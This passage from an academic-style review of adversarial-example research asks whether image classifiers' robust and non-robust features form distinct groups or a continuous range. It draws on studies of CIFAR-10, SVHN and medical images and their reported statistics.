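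If the fully trained network still classifies most new images correctly, its output is a useful non-robust feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, even though the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous for a related reason, which is that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all the data and differs only on slightly changed images. Critical radii therefore describe the functions a particular network has learned. They could form two clusters in one network and a continuous range in another trained on the same images.

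### Sorting adversarial images by their use of features

Crawford and colleagues turned Nakkiran's idea into a score for any adversarial image. They train four more networks in the same way as the attacked one and average their outputs. They then measure the distance between the averaged output distributions for the original and attacked images, and divide it by the typical distance between those for clean images from the original and target classes. A score of 1 means that the attack changed the averaged output as much as replacing the image with one from the target class typically would. A score near 0 means that the output barely changed, and Crawford and colleagues call such images adversarial bugs.

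The table shows the share of successful targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with scores below two cut-offs:

| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Below 0.01 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1/255 | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| Standard, 3/255 | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| Standard, 5/255 | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| Standard, 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained, 8/255 | 9.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained, 16/255 | 7.5% | 24.5% |
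| Adversarially trained, 32/255 | 0.7% | 3.5% |

At the smallest budget, either a quarter or two thirds of the attacks on the standard network count as bugs, depending on the cut-off. At the usual budget of 8/255, almost none do. Crawford and colleagues say that the two types of adversarial image probably lie on a continuous spectrum.

Their scores do bunch somewhat near 0. At 3/255, 32.3% of the scores are below 0.05 and only another 7.3% are between 0.05 and 0.10. But the score uses output probabilities, which hardly change until an image comes close to a class boundary. In a two-class problem, an attack that cuts the correct class's logit lead from 10 to 5 lowers its probability only from 99.995% to 99.3%. A smooth change inside the networks could therefore produce many scores near 0.

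A second measurement is closer to a critical radius. Crawford and colleagues searched for the smallest change that alters an image's predictive features, using gradients from the four other networks and checking success on the original one. These are the averages in the ℓ2 norm, with the spread they report:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.38 ± 0.21 | 0.65 ± 0.44 |
| Sharpness-aware | 0.38 ± 0.19 | 0.59 ± 0.41 |
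| Adversarial | 1.61 ± 0.81 | 1.03 ± 0.64 |

If the spreads are standard deviations across images, the smallest changes vary widely within each network, and on SVHN the ranges for standard and adversarial training overlap heavily. The usual budget of 0.5 is well within the range for standard CIFAR-10 networks. But these distances are for whole images, and each attack may alter many features at once.

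The middle row also shows that a network can resist attacks better without having more robust features. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. It raised accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of scores below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but it didn't change the smallest feature-changing perturbation. The gain came from removing bugs, so accuracy under attack can't be used to measure how robust a network's features are, especially at small budgets.

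### Usefulness across learning methods

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether non-robust features are useful in a sense that matters. They argue that a feature people also rely on should help under many training methods, while a shortcut may help under only one.

They built "robust" and "non-robust" training sets in the manner of Ilyas and colleagues, using supervised networks. Besides ordinary supervised learning, they tried three methods that learn features without labels:

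- Contrastive learning gives similar vectors to differently cropped or recoloured versions of one image.
- Masked image modelling fills in missing patches.
- Diffusion models remove added noise.

They then trained a linear head on each set of learned features. Their score is the accuracy on ordinary test images divided by the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on natural images.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust dataset scored 0.645 with supervised learning but no more than 0.141 with contrastive learning or a diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

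The design favours this conclusion. In the non-robust dataset, each picture shows one object, but a faint perturbation predicts the label of another. Storing the perturbation does little to help a method that never sees the labels. The inputs x₁ and x₂ from the earlier example predict the label equally well, but training a method to reconstruct the input would favour x₁, because it varies ten times as much. A low score can therefore mean that the method left out a predictive signal because it was faint.

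Faintness isn't the whole explanation, though. Li and colleagues also made non-robust datasets from models trained without labels, starting from random noise. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on each:

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked images | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
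| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Contrastive learning can evidently use faint patterns if they come from a contrastive model. Features from each source work best with that source's own method, although features from masked images work almost as well with contrastive learning.

The boundary between learning methods is gradual too. Li and colleagues, who write that the distinction isn't absolute, attacked a classifier that scored 78.5% on clean images. Attacking the full contrastive objective reduced accuracy to 70.3%, and attacking it without its image augmentations and extra projection layer reduced accuracy to 59.8%. An attack that only pushed the feature vector away from its original value reduced accuracy to 33.2%, and a direct attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%.

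Li and colleagues also dispute the robustness of the "robust" features. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, networks trained on one dataset of these features kept 3.5% accuracy with supervised learning and 0.2% with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that robust features alone aren't enough for a robust network. Crawford and colleagues instead attribute the low accuracy to the return of non-robust features, since most successful attacks on their own network trained on "robust" images changed predictive features. They explain this return by entanglement. A dataset can contain the pattern that a robust feature detects without forcing a new network to compute that feature, because fragile parts of the pattern also predict the label.

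### Medical images at two budgets

In Mouton and colleagues' random-target experiment on medical images, the new network also scored 81.6% on two-class chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. They attribute this accuracy to non-robust features alone, but they didn't run a permuted version, so some of it may come from leakage.

They also compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which they treat as relying mainly on robust features. Adversarial training at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points. On images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, it raised accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on PathMNIST and from 27.7% to 60.9% on eye scans. Only the chest X-rays didn't benefit. Noise and blur mostly alter high frequencies, and adversarially trained networks are often less sensitive to these, so the gain may not come from dropping a separate group of features.

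When Mouton and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget to 8/255, the adversarially trained networks became slightly less accurate on clean images. The networks trained on adversarial images improved slightly on some datasets and got worse on others, but stayed well above chance. Two budgets are too few to show whether features form a continuous range or two widely separated groups. A continuous range would produce these changes because a larger budget makes more features non-robust, but two groups could also produce them because adversarial training is harder at a larger budget.

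### Which studies scored single features

Almost all of this evidence concerns groups of features, whole networks or individual images:

| Study | What the researchers scored | Single features? |
|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | Accuracy of whole networks on rebuilt images | No |
| Goh, on leakage | Ten linear features, certified at one radius | Yes, but then used together |
| Nakkiran | Attack success and accuracy of whole networks | No |
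| Li and colleagues | Datasets, by the accuracy they lead to | No |
| Crawford and colleagues | Individual adversarial images | No |
| Mouton and colleagues | Accuracy of whole networks | No |

Goh's ten features all come from an adversarially trained classifier, so they can't show whether a standard network has a second group. Tsilivis and Kempe's map scores single functions, but only for fixed kernels and at one budget. Other researchers obtained two clear groups, but they had set the division themselves. Kim, Lee and Ro used a threshold on noise tolerance, and Elimadi built a 30-fold difference in scale into a toy model.

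### A threshold without a gap

A defender of the two labels can reply that a threshold doesn't need a gap to be meaningful. Lorries come in every weight, but a bridge's ten-tonne limit still determines which ones may cross. The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues don't require two clusters, and they say that people set the line by choosing which images count as similar.

Once the perturbation budget is fixed, the threshold determines which features hurt the network under attack and which ones it learns in reverse when trained on permuted labels. Adversarial training can also turn a smooth range of features into two sharply divided groups, as it did with MNIST pixels.

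This is a good defence of the definition, but the label depends only on the sign of the robust usefulness. For example, at a budget of 0.5, three linear features with a usefulness of 0.5 and critical radii of 0.51, 0.49 and 0.05 have a robust usefulness of 0.01, −0.01 and −4.5. The first two get different labels although they are almost identical, while the second and third share a label although an attacker can do far more damage through the third.

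Some claims do require a gap between robust and non-robust features. The claim that 40% of a layer's features are non-robust is informative about the network only if the figure stays about the same when the perturbation budget ε changes moderately. Similarly, deleting the non-robust features is well defined at a given ε, but if robustness varies continuously, a slightly different budget would change which features are deleted.
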